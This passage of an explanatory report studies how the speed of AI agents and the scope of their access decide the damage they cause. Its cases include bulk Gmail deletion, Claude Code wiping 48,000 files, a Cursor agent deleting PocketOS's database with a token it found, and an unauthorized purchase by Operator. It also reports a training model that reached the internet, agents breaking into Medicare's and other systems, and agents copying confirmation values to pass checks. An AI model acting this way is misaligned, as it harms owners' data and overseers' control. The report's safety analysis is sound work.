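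Moving a single message to the trash uses 20 quota units, so an agent can trash 300 messages a minute one by one. A batchModify request, which changes the labels on many messages at once, uses 50 units. Muhammad's *Gmail API batchDelete*, a guide from the software company Nylas, explains that Gmail treats the trash as a label, so an agent can also use this request to trash messages in bulk. Google's *Method: users.messages.batchModify* sets a maximum of 1,000 messages per request. The quota allows 120 of these requests a minute, which can trash 120,000 messages.

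The agent must also look up the messages' IDs. One list request uses 5 units and returns up to 500 IDs, so finding 50,000 messages takes 100 requests and 500 units. Trashing them takes another 50 requests and 2,500 units. The total is 3,000 units, half of the app's per-minute limit for that account.

| Method | Clicks or requests | Time to clear 50,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, one message per click | 50,000 | 66 hours |
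| Screen, one page of 50 at a time | 2,000 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Screen, every match selected | 4 | 19 seconds |
| API, one message trashed per request | 50,100 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| API, 1,000 messages trashed per request | 150 | 30 seconds |

The API times hold only if the agent uses its quota at a steady pace and Gmail keeps up. Real jobs can fall short. In the forum thread *Gmail API bulk email deletion inconsistencies*, a developer reports trying to trash 140,000 emails in batches of 1,000. Only about 80,000 reached the trash, and the developer did not know why. That is still more emails than this example's entire mailbox contains.

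The time needed to empty a mailbox depends much more on the number of messages per action than on whether the agent uses the screen or the API. The two bulk methods take about the same time. An agent that clears one page at a time on screen is slightly faster than one that trashes single messages through the API as fast as Google allows.

### Counting requests and counting objects

Gmail's rate limit does not protect the mailbox because the number of quota units a request uses hardly depends on how many messages it changes. Trashing 1,000 messages one by one uses 20,000 units and takes more than three minutes. Trashing them with one bulk request uses 50 units, a 400-fold reduction by Muhammad's calculation. If Google counted 20 units per message in both cases, emptying the mailbox would take nearly three hours by either method.

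Limiting an agent to one bulk API request a minute would make it too slow for most useful work, but it could still trash 1,000 messages a minute. An agent clicking the bin icon on screen trashes about 13 in that time.

Google defines a quota unit as a measure of "Gmail resource usage" and did not design these quotas to prevent deletions. A bulk request presumably puts less load on its servers than 1,000 separate ones. Fetching one message in full uses 60 units, so an agent that read all 50,000 before deciding what to trash would use 3 million units, which takes more than eight hours. The rate limit therefore slows down a careful agent far more than one that trashes everything without reading it.

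An app can use up to 1.2 million units a minute across all its users, enough to empty 400 mailboxes of this size. Google also sets a daily threshold of 80 million units, but it plans to charge apps that exceed it rather than block their deletions. AI agents that use Google's Gmail server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools, get the same limit as other software, 6,000 units a minute for each user.

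For sent mail, Google sets a daily limit on each account. Google's *Resolve errors* explains that API programs, Gmail's web page and other mail software all share this limit, so an agent cannot get around it by switching from the screen to the API. The API also restricts each email to 500 recipients, which caps k.

Such limits are valuable for sending because sending, unlike deleting, cannot be undone from the trash. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, gave his agent access to iMessage and it sent more than 500 unwanted messages. A daily cap of 50 messages would have prevented at least 450 of them if they all went out on one day. Google notes, however, that several minutes can pass between a Gmail account exceeding its sending limit and the API starting to refuse messages.

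### Trash and permanent deletion

Every method in the table moves the messages to the trash, where their owner can restore them for 30 days. On a company account, an administrator can restore them for 25 days after that, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Restoring a single message through the API uses 5 quota units, so a program could restore all 50,000 one by one in about 42 minutes.

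Archived mail isn't destroyed, but it can be harder to put back where it was because it is mixed in with messages the owner archived on purpose, perhaps over many years. Gmail returns an empty response to a successful bulk request, so the agent's own log may be the only convenient record of which messages it moved.

The API can also delete messages permanently, without putting them in the trash first. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* warns that this "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead. But permanently deleting a message uses 10 quota units and trashing it uses 20, so the quota lets an agent that handles messages one at a time permanently delete them twice as fast as it can trash them.

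Permanent deletion also has a bulk method, batchDelete, which uses 50 units per request, the same as trashing in bulk. Google's *Method: users.messages.batchDelete* gives no maximum number of messages per request, but Muhammad quotes a limit of 1,000 from Google's documentation for Python programmers. With that limit, an agent could permanently delete the whole mailbox using the same 3,000 units.

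Permissions limit the damage better than the quota does. A program needs full access to the mailbox to delete mail permanently, but it can move mail to the trash with a narrower permission, gmail.modify. gmcli, another command-line tool for Gmail, requests only the narrower permission, so neither a bug in the tool nor an agent using it can permanently delete mail.

gog, the tool that Yue's agent used, has a command for permanent deletion, but it works only if the owner has granted full access. If that access is missing, gog can print the exact command for requesting it. The owner still has to consent, but an agent that also controls the owner's logged-in browser might be able to click through the consent page.

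A screen-operating agent in a logged-in browser needs no extra permission to delete mail permanently, because Gmail's web page has a link that empties the trash. After moving all 50,000 messages to the trash with four clicks, the agent needs about three more to open the trash, click the link and confirm. The seven clicks take 33 seconds, plus the time Google's servers take to move the mail. An API-calling agent restricted to gmail.modify cannot permanently delete messages, so in this case the screen-operating agent can do more damage even though its interface is slower.

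On a company account, an administrator can recover permanently deleted mail for 25 days, though Google excludes drafts, labels and messages deleted from the spam folder. A personal account has no administrator, and Tom's Hardware describes the inbox in Yue's case as personal.

### Confirmations, counts and undo buttons

When a user performs a bulk action on a screen, the page often shows how many items they have selected, asks for confirmation and offers an undo button. Bulk API requests usually have none of these safeguards. Muhammad points out that batchDelete offers no trial run and no way to undo a deletion.

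Gmail's web page has versions of all three safeguards. It shows the total when a user selects everything in a folder such as the inbox, although for a search it often shows "many" instead of a number. It asks the user to confirm before applying an action to every match. After an ordinary deletion, it shows an "Undo" link for a few seconds.

These features can catch a mistake. In Muhammad's example, someone searching for mail more than a year old (older_than:1y) types "1d" instead of "1y" and selects everything more than a day old. An agent that expects a few hundred old newsletters and sees a total of 50,000 can cancel. An agent using the API can catch the mistake this way only if its code counts the IDs before sending the deletion request. Muhammad recommends doing this, along with checking the subjects and senders of five random messages and saving a copy of everything first.

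The safeguards do much less when the agent has made the wrong decision and is carrying it out correctly. Yue's agent was trying to trash everything old, so a confirmation dialog would have delayed it by only one click, or about five seconds. The dialog would also have appeared on the Mac mini, where the agent could answer it, while Yue was holding her phone. A hijacked agent would confirm too, because it would also be trying to delete the mail. The "Undo" link helps only if someone is watching the screen during the few seconds it is there.

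HubSpot, the customer database in the earlier example, requires a stronger confirmation. Users can also select every contact in a view of its contact list, but they have to type the number of contacts before deleting them in bulk. This is a good check on people, who often click "OK" out of habit. An agent can copy the number from the dialog. It would tick the box, select all contacts, click "Delete", type the number and confirm. These five actions would take 24 seconds at GPT-6 Astra's rate.

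HubSpot's 90-day restore period also covers these deletions, which helps if nobody was watching when the agent clicked. Muhammad suggests adding a similar delay to Gmail scripts by moving messages to the trash first and having a second job permanently delete them seven days later.

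## 48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds, and the time it takes to stop an agent

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covered the post, which is no longer online. The figures are the developer's own, and nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*). The agent deleted the files by running shell commands on the developer's computer, without using a graphical interface or an API.

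### How a cleanup script reached the live files

The developer was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the agent was told to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the project's test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

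The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. A safe cleanup script removes each link without touching the files it leads to. According to the developer's analysis, this script left the links in place and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files belonging to the old mirror.

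The script also reached the .git folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project history that developers normally use to undo mistakes. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived but the stored file contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of missing files but not restore them. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK reports that the developer got any files back, and SC Media UK calls the file history unrecoverable. The value of u in the damage formula was therefore probably close to zero.

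The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. By then the script had already finished.

Tighter access would have helped more than a clearer instruction. The agent had already been told to leave the originals alone, but a bug in its script deleted them anyway. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can touch, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows. A sandbox that allowed deletions only inside the mirror, and checked where each junction led, would have reduced S to the 7,332 files that the agent was supposed to delete.

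### What a slower script would have saved

The script deleted an average of 468 live files a second. With a limit of one deletion a second, it would have deleted at most 103 files in the same period. A screen-operating agent that deleted one file per action at GPT-6 Astra's measured rate would have deleted about 22.

As with the mailbox, the limit would have to count deletions, because the agent started the script with a single command. A screen-operating agent could delete a whole folder in File Explorer with two actions, but Windows normally moves the folder to the Recycle Bin, so the owner has a better chance of recovering it.

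Limiting a script to one deletion a second would also have stretched the cleanup the developer wanted to two hours, and many users would switch such a limit off. A quota on total deletions fits this job better. With a quota of 7,500, a correct script could have removed the old mirror at full speed. The faulty one would have hit the quota after about 14 seconds, and more than 40,000 live files would have survived even if nobody was watching.

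### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a halting time of 35 seconds for the company's own research systems. If the script deleted files at a steady pace, stopping it after 35 seconds would have saved about 31,800 live files, after it had already deleted about 16,400.

OpenAI manages research workloads centrally through a system called Control Room. After a stop order, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The servers that run the model cut off the output, so the stop order works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into their program. Those servers check that a workload still has permission to use the model and store the result for a short time, which causes the delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control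 Room itself fails, output to research workloads using frontier models also stops.

The 35 seconds start with the stop order, so they don't include the time a person or monitoring program takes to notice the problem and give the order. If that had taken more than 68 seconds in the developer's case, the script would have finished before the halt took effect.

The 35-second figure also applies to the model's output, but a script that is already running can continue without it. Cutting off the model one second after the first deletion would have saved no files unless something also ended the script on the developer's computer. The owner of the overflowing mailbox stopped the programs on her computer by killing the processes on her Mac mini. A system for halting agents that run commands therefore has to stop both the model and the programs the agent has started.

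### How long organizations take

OpenAI built Control Room after it was slow to stop one of its own training runs. On September 20, 2026, a model in training reached the internet. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

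Halting the agent took about 90% of the total time in that case. If the halt had worked in 35 seconds, the same alert and response could have ended the run in under 19 minutes.

Most companies are probably slower to notice. In a survey of 600 chief information security officers about the risk of AI agents acting as insiders, detection and response took an average of 15 hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). The security company Trellix ran the survey and sells detection and response products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Survey answers are also weaker evidence than logs of actual incidents.

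The table applies these stopping times to the developer's 48,218 live files, at three speeds of deletion:

| Time from first deletion to stop | Lost at 468 files a second | Lost at 1 file a second | Lost at 0.21 files a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 16,400 | 35 | 7 |
| 103 seconds | 48,218 | 103 | 22 |
| 19 minutes (OpenAI's alert with a 35-second halt) | 48,218 | 1,100 | 230 |
| 2 hours 48 minutes (OpenAI's run in September) | 48,218 | 10,100 | 2,100 |
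| 15 hours (survey average) | 48,218 | 48,218 | 11,300 |

At the script's real speed, every organization in the table would have stopped it too late. At one file a second, the faster halt would have saved about 9,000 files. Slowing an agent down and stopping it sooner therefore work best together. An agent that deletes one file every five seconds still deletes almost a quarter of the project's files if nobody stops it for 15 hours.

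### How users find out

In some of these cases, users learned of the damage by accident. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes asking OpenAI's Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex started deleting the whole C: drive. The user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared for some application files, and lost about 700 GB. An agent with wider permissions would have produced fewer of these errors, and the user might have noticed even later.

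Another user, Saw_Moe, lost a week's work on a web application. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe's post on Google's developer forum, quotes the agent's explanation that it had tried to delete one conflicting folder and had accidentally deleted the whole application directory. The agent added that the command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Deleting a small web project normally takes far less time, so the command may have hung after deleting the files. The agent's account may also be wrong, but if the timing is right, nobody stopped the command in those 16 minutes.

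Both agents ran shell commands, which give a user little to watch. A deletion command can remove thousands of files without printing their names. Saw_Moe's agent used the Windows command rd with the /q ("quiet") option, which turns off the confirmation prompt. Rows disappearing from a screen would be easier to spot, but only for users who are watching, and many people check on their agents only occasionally.

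These posts show that people sometimes notice an agent's mistake late, but they don't show how often, because people who catch a mistake after three files have little reason to post about it.

No person could watch every action at a large AI company. OpenAI gives this as one reason for its strict controls on research, since training involves huge numbers of actions that people do not review individually. It also uses larger teams of agents in research than in ordinary products, including 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Programs therefore monitor the actions, and 日本時事新聞 reports that they cover everything frontier models produce in research and internal use.

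OpenAI also generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, a program that looks for risky actions and refers them back to the user. Because the check comes before the action, it can prevent the damage instead of shortening T, but only if the reviewer spots the mistake. The Claude Code developer had asked for a rebuilt mirror, so a request to delete the old one would have looked reasonable. To refuse it, a reviewer would have had to notice that the script would follow junctions, or do a test run and notice that the script would delete 55,550 files instead of 7,332.

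Noticing an agent's first mistake late is also dangerous because the agent's next actions can make it worse, according to the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). An agent that tries to repair a damaged disk, for example, may write new data over deleted files that recovery software could still have found. The Claude Code agent did better in this respect because it told its user to stop.

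### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, which is run by the agency Services Australia. The agent accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government learned of this in September. The following timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which is based on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch and on OpenAI's account.

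| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach | about 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| September 15 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

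OpenAI took about eight weeks to detect the breach and almost four more to notify agencies. It found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation activity after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Better monitoring could have shortened the time to detection. OpenAI then chose to delay notification because, it says, it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. It also says that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

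Its email then went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government as well.

A slow agent would have been no safer here. An agent acting once every five seconds could have carried out about a million actions in the 58 days before OpenAI noticed. The Medicare agent had presumably finished its task well before that, so T was probably much shorter than 58 days.

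Late discovery mainly lowers u. If the agent had deleted records instead of reading them, both of Gmail's recovery periods would have run out by the time OpenAI noticed. A HubSpot customer would have had six days left to restore deleted contacts on the day OpenAI sent its email. The owner's chance of restoring anything would have depended on how soon another company told them.

Once an agent has read a file, a waiting period cannot undo that. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to TechSpot. But the agent had also found a security flaw that let anyone run instructions on the server through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. If the agency did not know about the flaw, it had no reason to fix it until OpenAI's email arrived, and other intruders could have used it in the meantime.

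TechTarget reports that another breach went undetected for months. It was one of three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

### Counting incidents by route

Most of the deletions described so far involved typed commands. The agents in the Claude Code, Codex and Saw_Moe cases used a shell, as did the agent that emptied the mailbox. Four cases are too few to compare the shell with other routes, and they come largely from people who use coding agents, which normally have a shell.

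Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is a larger collection, with 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in showing that agents are dangerous, because it sells security software, including a product called Agent Guardian. Still, the cases support the view that ordinary mistakes are enough to cause harm.

Finding the safest route would require knowing how many tasks agents carry out through screens, APIs and shells, as well as how many of the 188 cases involved each one. If agents carry out ten times as many tasks through shells as through screens, ten times as many shell incidents would mean the same risk per task.

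Reporting bias also makes the comparison harder. An agent that wipes a project in two minutes is more likely to be reported than one that clicks the wrong button 20 times and only annoys its user. Counts based on public reports therefore tend to overrepresent fast, large losses relative to slow, small ones. Companies could correct some of this by publishing failures that did little or no damage. OpenAI now says it investigates every breakdown of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, according to 日本時事新聞.

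## One API call that deleted a company's database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS with a single API request. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Halting the agent after that request could not have limited the damage, whereas a quick halt can still save most of the files when a script is deleting 48,000 of them one after another.

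### From a test task to the live database

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, describes what happened. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on the servers of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

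To do this, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a volumeDelete request with the ID of the volume that held PocketOS's production data, the live records of its customers. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, but does not say when the nine seconds began.

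Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The company restored that copy and spent Saturday rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, staff at rental desks had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule in its instructions against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the quoted wording fits the rules it was running under. The rule named Git commands, which do not include deleting a volume.

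### Where the accounts differ

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the same request as Crane's post and also says that the agent found the token on the user's machine. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", but according to both Crane and Railway, it had that access only because somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

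The retellings also disagree about whether PocketOS lost its data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". That matched Crane's Saturday post, but by Sunday Railway had recovered everything. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. The API call had also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their servers.

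Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the damage formula, u ended up close to one, but restoring the data did not undo the rental firms' lost Saturday.

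The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one that works only in a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. However, these narrower tokens limit where a program can act but don't limit what it can do there, so Crane's request for a token that could only change domains was reasonable.

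### Why a rate limit could not have helped

Crane lists the lack of a "rate-limit or destructive-operation cooldown" as one of the API's failings. But this was the agent's first deletion request, so even a strict rate limit would have allowed it.

In the formula, k was the whole database. Once a single action can destroy everything within reach, the speed, the number of sessions and the time to stop all drop out, leaving:

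damage = S × (1 − u)

OpenAI's 35-second halt would have come 26 seconds too late. Slowing the agent to one action an hour would have delayed the loss, but the delay helps only if somebody is checking what the agent plans to do next.

Limits that count objects instead of requests would protect a mailbox, but they work less well here because Railway treats a volume as one object, however many reservations it contains. Railway does track how much data each volume holds, so it could require a person's approval before a program deletes more than, say, a gigabyte. Because this check depends on the size of a single action, it would work no matter how fast the program acted.

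A cooldown that starts after the first deletion would protect later volumes but not the first. A cooldown that delayed the first deletion would be the same kind of protection Railway already offered to customers who used its dashboard.

### The same deletion through the dashboard

In April 2026, deleting a Railway volume through the dashboard had very different results from deleting one through the API. Railway changed the API within days of the PocketOS case.

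| | Dashboard, April 2026 | API, April 2026 | API after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user or agent does | Stages the deletion, reviews it, clicks "Deploy" | Sends one request | Sends one request |
| Wait before Railway destroys the data | 48 hours | None | 48 hours |
| Email with a link to restore the volume | Yes | No | Yes |

A screen-operating agent would have needed perhaps six actions in the dashboard, or about half a minute at GPT-6 Astra's measured rate. That delay alone would not have helped, since Crane needed minutes to react. The dashboard's protection came from its waiting period and email, which the API route lacked.

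The review step might have helped too. Railway's *Staged Changes* explains that the dashboard collects changes and shows the old and new values before applying them. An agent that believed it was working in staging might have noticed the production volume in that list, or it might have clicked "Deploy" without checking, as the mailbox agent would have clicked through a confirmation.

In August 2026 a Railway user described having to type a name into the dashboard's "Destructive Changes" dialog before going ahead (alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*). It is unclear whether the dialog existed in April. Crane wants confirmations "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". His first example is typing the volume's name, but an agent can copy a name as easily as it can copy HubSpot's contact count. His other examples, approval by text message or email, would work if the agent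 could not read the owner's messages.

Railway had a check of that kind for customers who turned on two-factor authentication. It requires extra verification from them before destructive actions, normally a code from an app on the owner's phone. Railway's command-line tool also has a confirmation prompt for deleting a volume, but the example in the tool's help text includes the option "--yes", so an agent that copies the example skips the prompt.

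Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), which announced the change to the API, offers another explanation: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Cases on Railway's own support forum count against this. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a database with two conflicting volumes used the same API request to delete the wrong one (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). The customer's post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the deletion was permanent. The thread does not show whether anybody looked for a disaster backup like the one that saved PocketOS.

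In May, another report of a deleted database apparently turned out to be a false alarm. Railway's built-in assistant had responded quickly to a crashed database with a mistaken proposal to remove its volume and create a new one, and the alarmed owner reported that the agent had wiped everything (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so the data should still have been there. The assistant works through a fixed set of tools rather than by clicking, and Railway stages its destructive operations for the user to review.

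### How delayed deletion works

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* sets out the dashboard's procedure in detail:

1. The server checks that the user may work in that environment. For a destructive change, the user must be an administrator and pass the two-factor check if the account has one.
2. A background program writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's record. The files stay on the disk.
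3. The program emails the administrators.
4. It then waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to run out.
5. If somebody cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
6. Otherwise, a second program detaches the volume from any service that uses it, destroys the files on the host machine and tidies up the records.

If the procedure fails partway, the program clears the deletion time and reports the error, so a fault tends to leave the data in place. Abdelwahab summarizes the idea as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The service applies the delay to everyone, no matter how fast an agent works. The window is 48 hours, compared with Crane's nine seconds.

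The code in Abdelwahab's article also shows that the deletion runs immediately if a request doesn't include an instruction to delay it. Railway had introduced the waiting period for whole projects in March 2025 and for volumes that August (*Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025), but it left the API unchanged. Railway did warn users in the API's manual that the request would permanently delete the volume and all its data, but the agent admitted to Crane that it had not read Railway's documentation.

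A small fix now makes a volumeDelete request start the same 48-hour wait. Programs that relied on the old request still work, and agents need no new instructions.

After a delete request, the API still returns "true" without mentioning the waiting period, and the volume still appears in lists. In August 2026 one user thought the deletion had failed and tried several other ways to delete the volume before Railway explained the wait (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The repeated attempts did no harm, but an agent that thinks its deletion has failed may look for a more forceful command, and the waiting period does not cover some of Railway's.

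### What a 48-hour window leaves exposed

One of those commands is "wipe", which empties a volume without deleting it. A customer who lost production data in May 2026 learned from a forum reply that a deleted volume could be recovered for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" after a wipe (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*).

Commands run inside the database are another gap in protection. Later that month, a DROP SCHEMA command destroyed the bookings, customer list and financial records of a children's education business. The owner had read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of recovery (docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply called it "a completely different scenario", because the volume was intact and Railway could not reverse individual database commands. The owner had saved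 a copy of the database's files and was trying to reconstruct the records from its logs. Railway's servers handle a command like this as ordinary use of the database, so permissions inside the database have to provide the protection.

The window also has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. A 48-hour window would cover the 15 hours that security chiefs reported as their average time to detect and respond, but not the eight weeks that OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. It could also run out over an ordinary weekend. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before an office that shuts for the weekend reopened. PocketOS would have noticed in time because its customers work on Saturdays, but the loss of a volume of old invoices could go unnoticed until Monday.

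The restoration email helps only if somebody sees it. An agent that manages the owner's inbox might archive it, and a hijacked agent could delete it on purpose. On April 10, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted an entire Railway project with its databases, and that no restoration email had arrived (thwu1, 2026, *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*). Nobody in the thread established why the email hadn't arrived.

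Waiting also has drawbacks, though they are mostly small. Railway keeps charging for storage, which came to about two cents a month for meirelon's 116-megabyte volume. A deleted volume still counts toward the customer's limit, and one user on the free plan could not reinstall a service until the 48 hours were over (*Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*).

Legal erasure is a harder case because some data must be deleted permanently. Railway told alfer-svg that nobody, including its own staff, could shorten the two-day window. That delay should rarely matter for a request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which generally gives organizations a month to respond. Longer windows are more likely to conflict with that deadline, so services tend to provide a way to bypass them, such as HubSpot's separate request for permanent deletion. Roboflow's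 *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that users can empty immediately. An agent with permission to empty the trash can remove this protection, so the owner should withhold that permission even if the agent is allowed to delete data.

Delayed deletion protects only against deletion. On March 30, 2026, a faulty update at Railway may have shown some users' private pages to other people for 52 minutes, according to a summary of Cooper (2026), in *Incident Report*. To prevent this kind of harm, the delay has to come before the data is sent, as it does in some mail programs that hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send".

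### Backups within the blast radius

Crane's sharpest complaint was about the backups, which he called "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Each backup takes up little space because it stores only what has changed and shares the rest with the live volume. The owner can restore yesterday's version after a bad edit, but an agent that can wipe the volume can destroy the data and its backups together. Another page of Railway's documentation acknowledges this limit and recommends exporting the database separately to protect against deletion.

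The same thing happened on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, two months before the PocketOS case. Grigorev (2026), *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes the incident at DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers that Alexey Grigorev runs. On February 26, a single command from Claude Code deleted the school's database, servers and network, along with every automated snapshot. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, and one table had 1,943,200 rows.

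The command was "terraform destroy". Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud resources, and it keeps a state file listing everything it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without that file, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started building duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across for comparison. The agent loaded it, which put the real system back on Terraform's list, and said that a destroy command would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one.

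Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev says that this mistake only created the duplicates, and that the live system became at risk when the correct file was back in place.

Unlike Crane, Grigorev was following the agent's work and read its plan before it acted. The plan sounded reasonable, so he let it go ahead. A list of what the command was about to remove would have helped him more than a slower agent, since a similar list had alerted him earlier that evening. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for the user to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

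The agent had also warned Grigorev against putting his new website in the same Terraform setup as the school. Keeping them separate would have reduced S, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

AWS found a snapshot that was invisible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Like Crane, he got his data back from a copy he couldn't see or restore himself, and neither of them could have counted on that. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has turned on deletion protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database until somebody switches it off. He acknowledges that an agent with enough access could switch it off too, but deleting the database would then take two steps. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

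A single deletion can remove every copy of a company's data held with one provider, even when no AI is involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the cloud systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, including its copies in other regions. Only a backup with another company saved the data.

### One unwanted purchase through a screen

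A single action can also do all the damage when an agent works through a screen. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that clicked through sites in its own web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Fowler writes in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald that he walked away while the agent clicked around the grocery site Instacart, and a few minutes later his phone showed a card payment. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority fee and other charges, for a total of $31.43.

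Operator was slow enough for a person to stop it, but Fowler had left the room and the first alert came after the payment. Even if he had stayed, he would mostly have seen it doing the search he had asked for, since only the last few clicks placed the order.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so. OpenAI said it had also trained Operator to hand control to the user when a site needed payment details, but Instacart already had Fowler's card on file and didn't need to ask for them. Fowler had logged in so that the agent could compare prices, but the login also let it spend money, much as Crane's token for web domains could also delete a database.

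Both of Operator's safeguards depended on the model to trigger them, and the rule that Cursor's agent broke depended on the model to follow it. Fowler could have enforced a check by removing the saved card before he logged in. Operator could still have searched for eggs, but it would have needed him to pay for them.

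## An experiment on what decides the damage in a database

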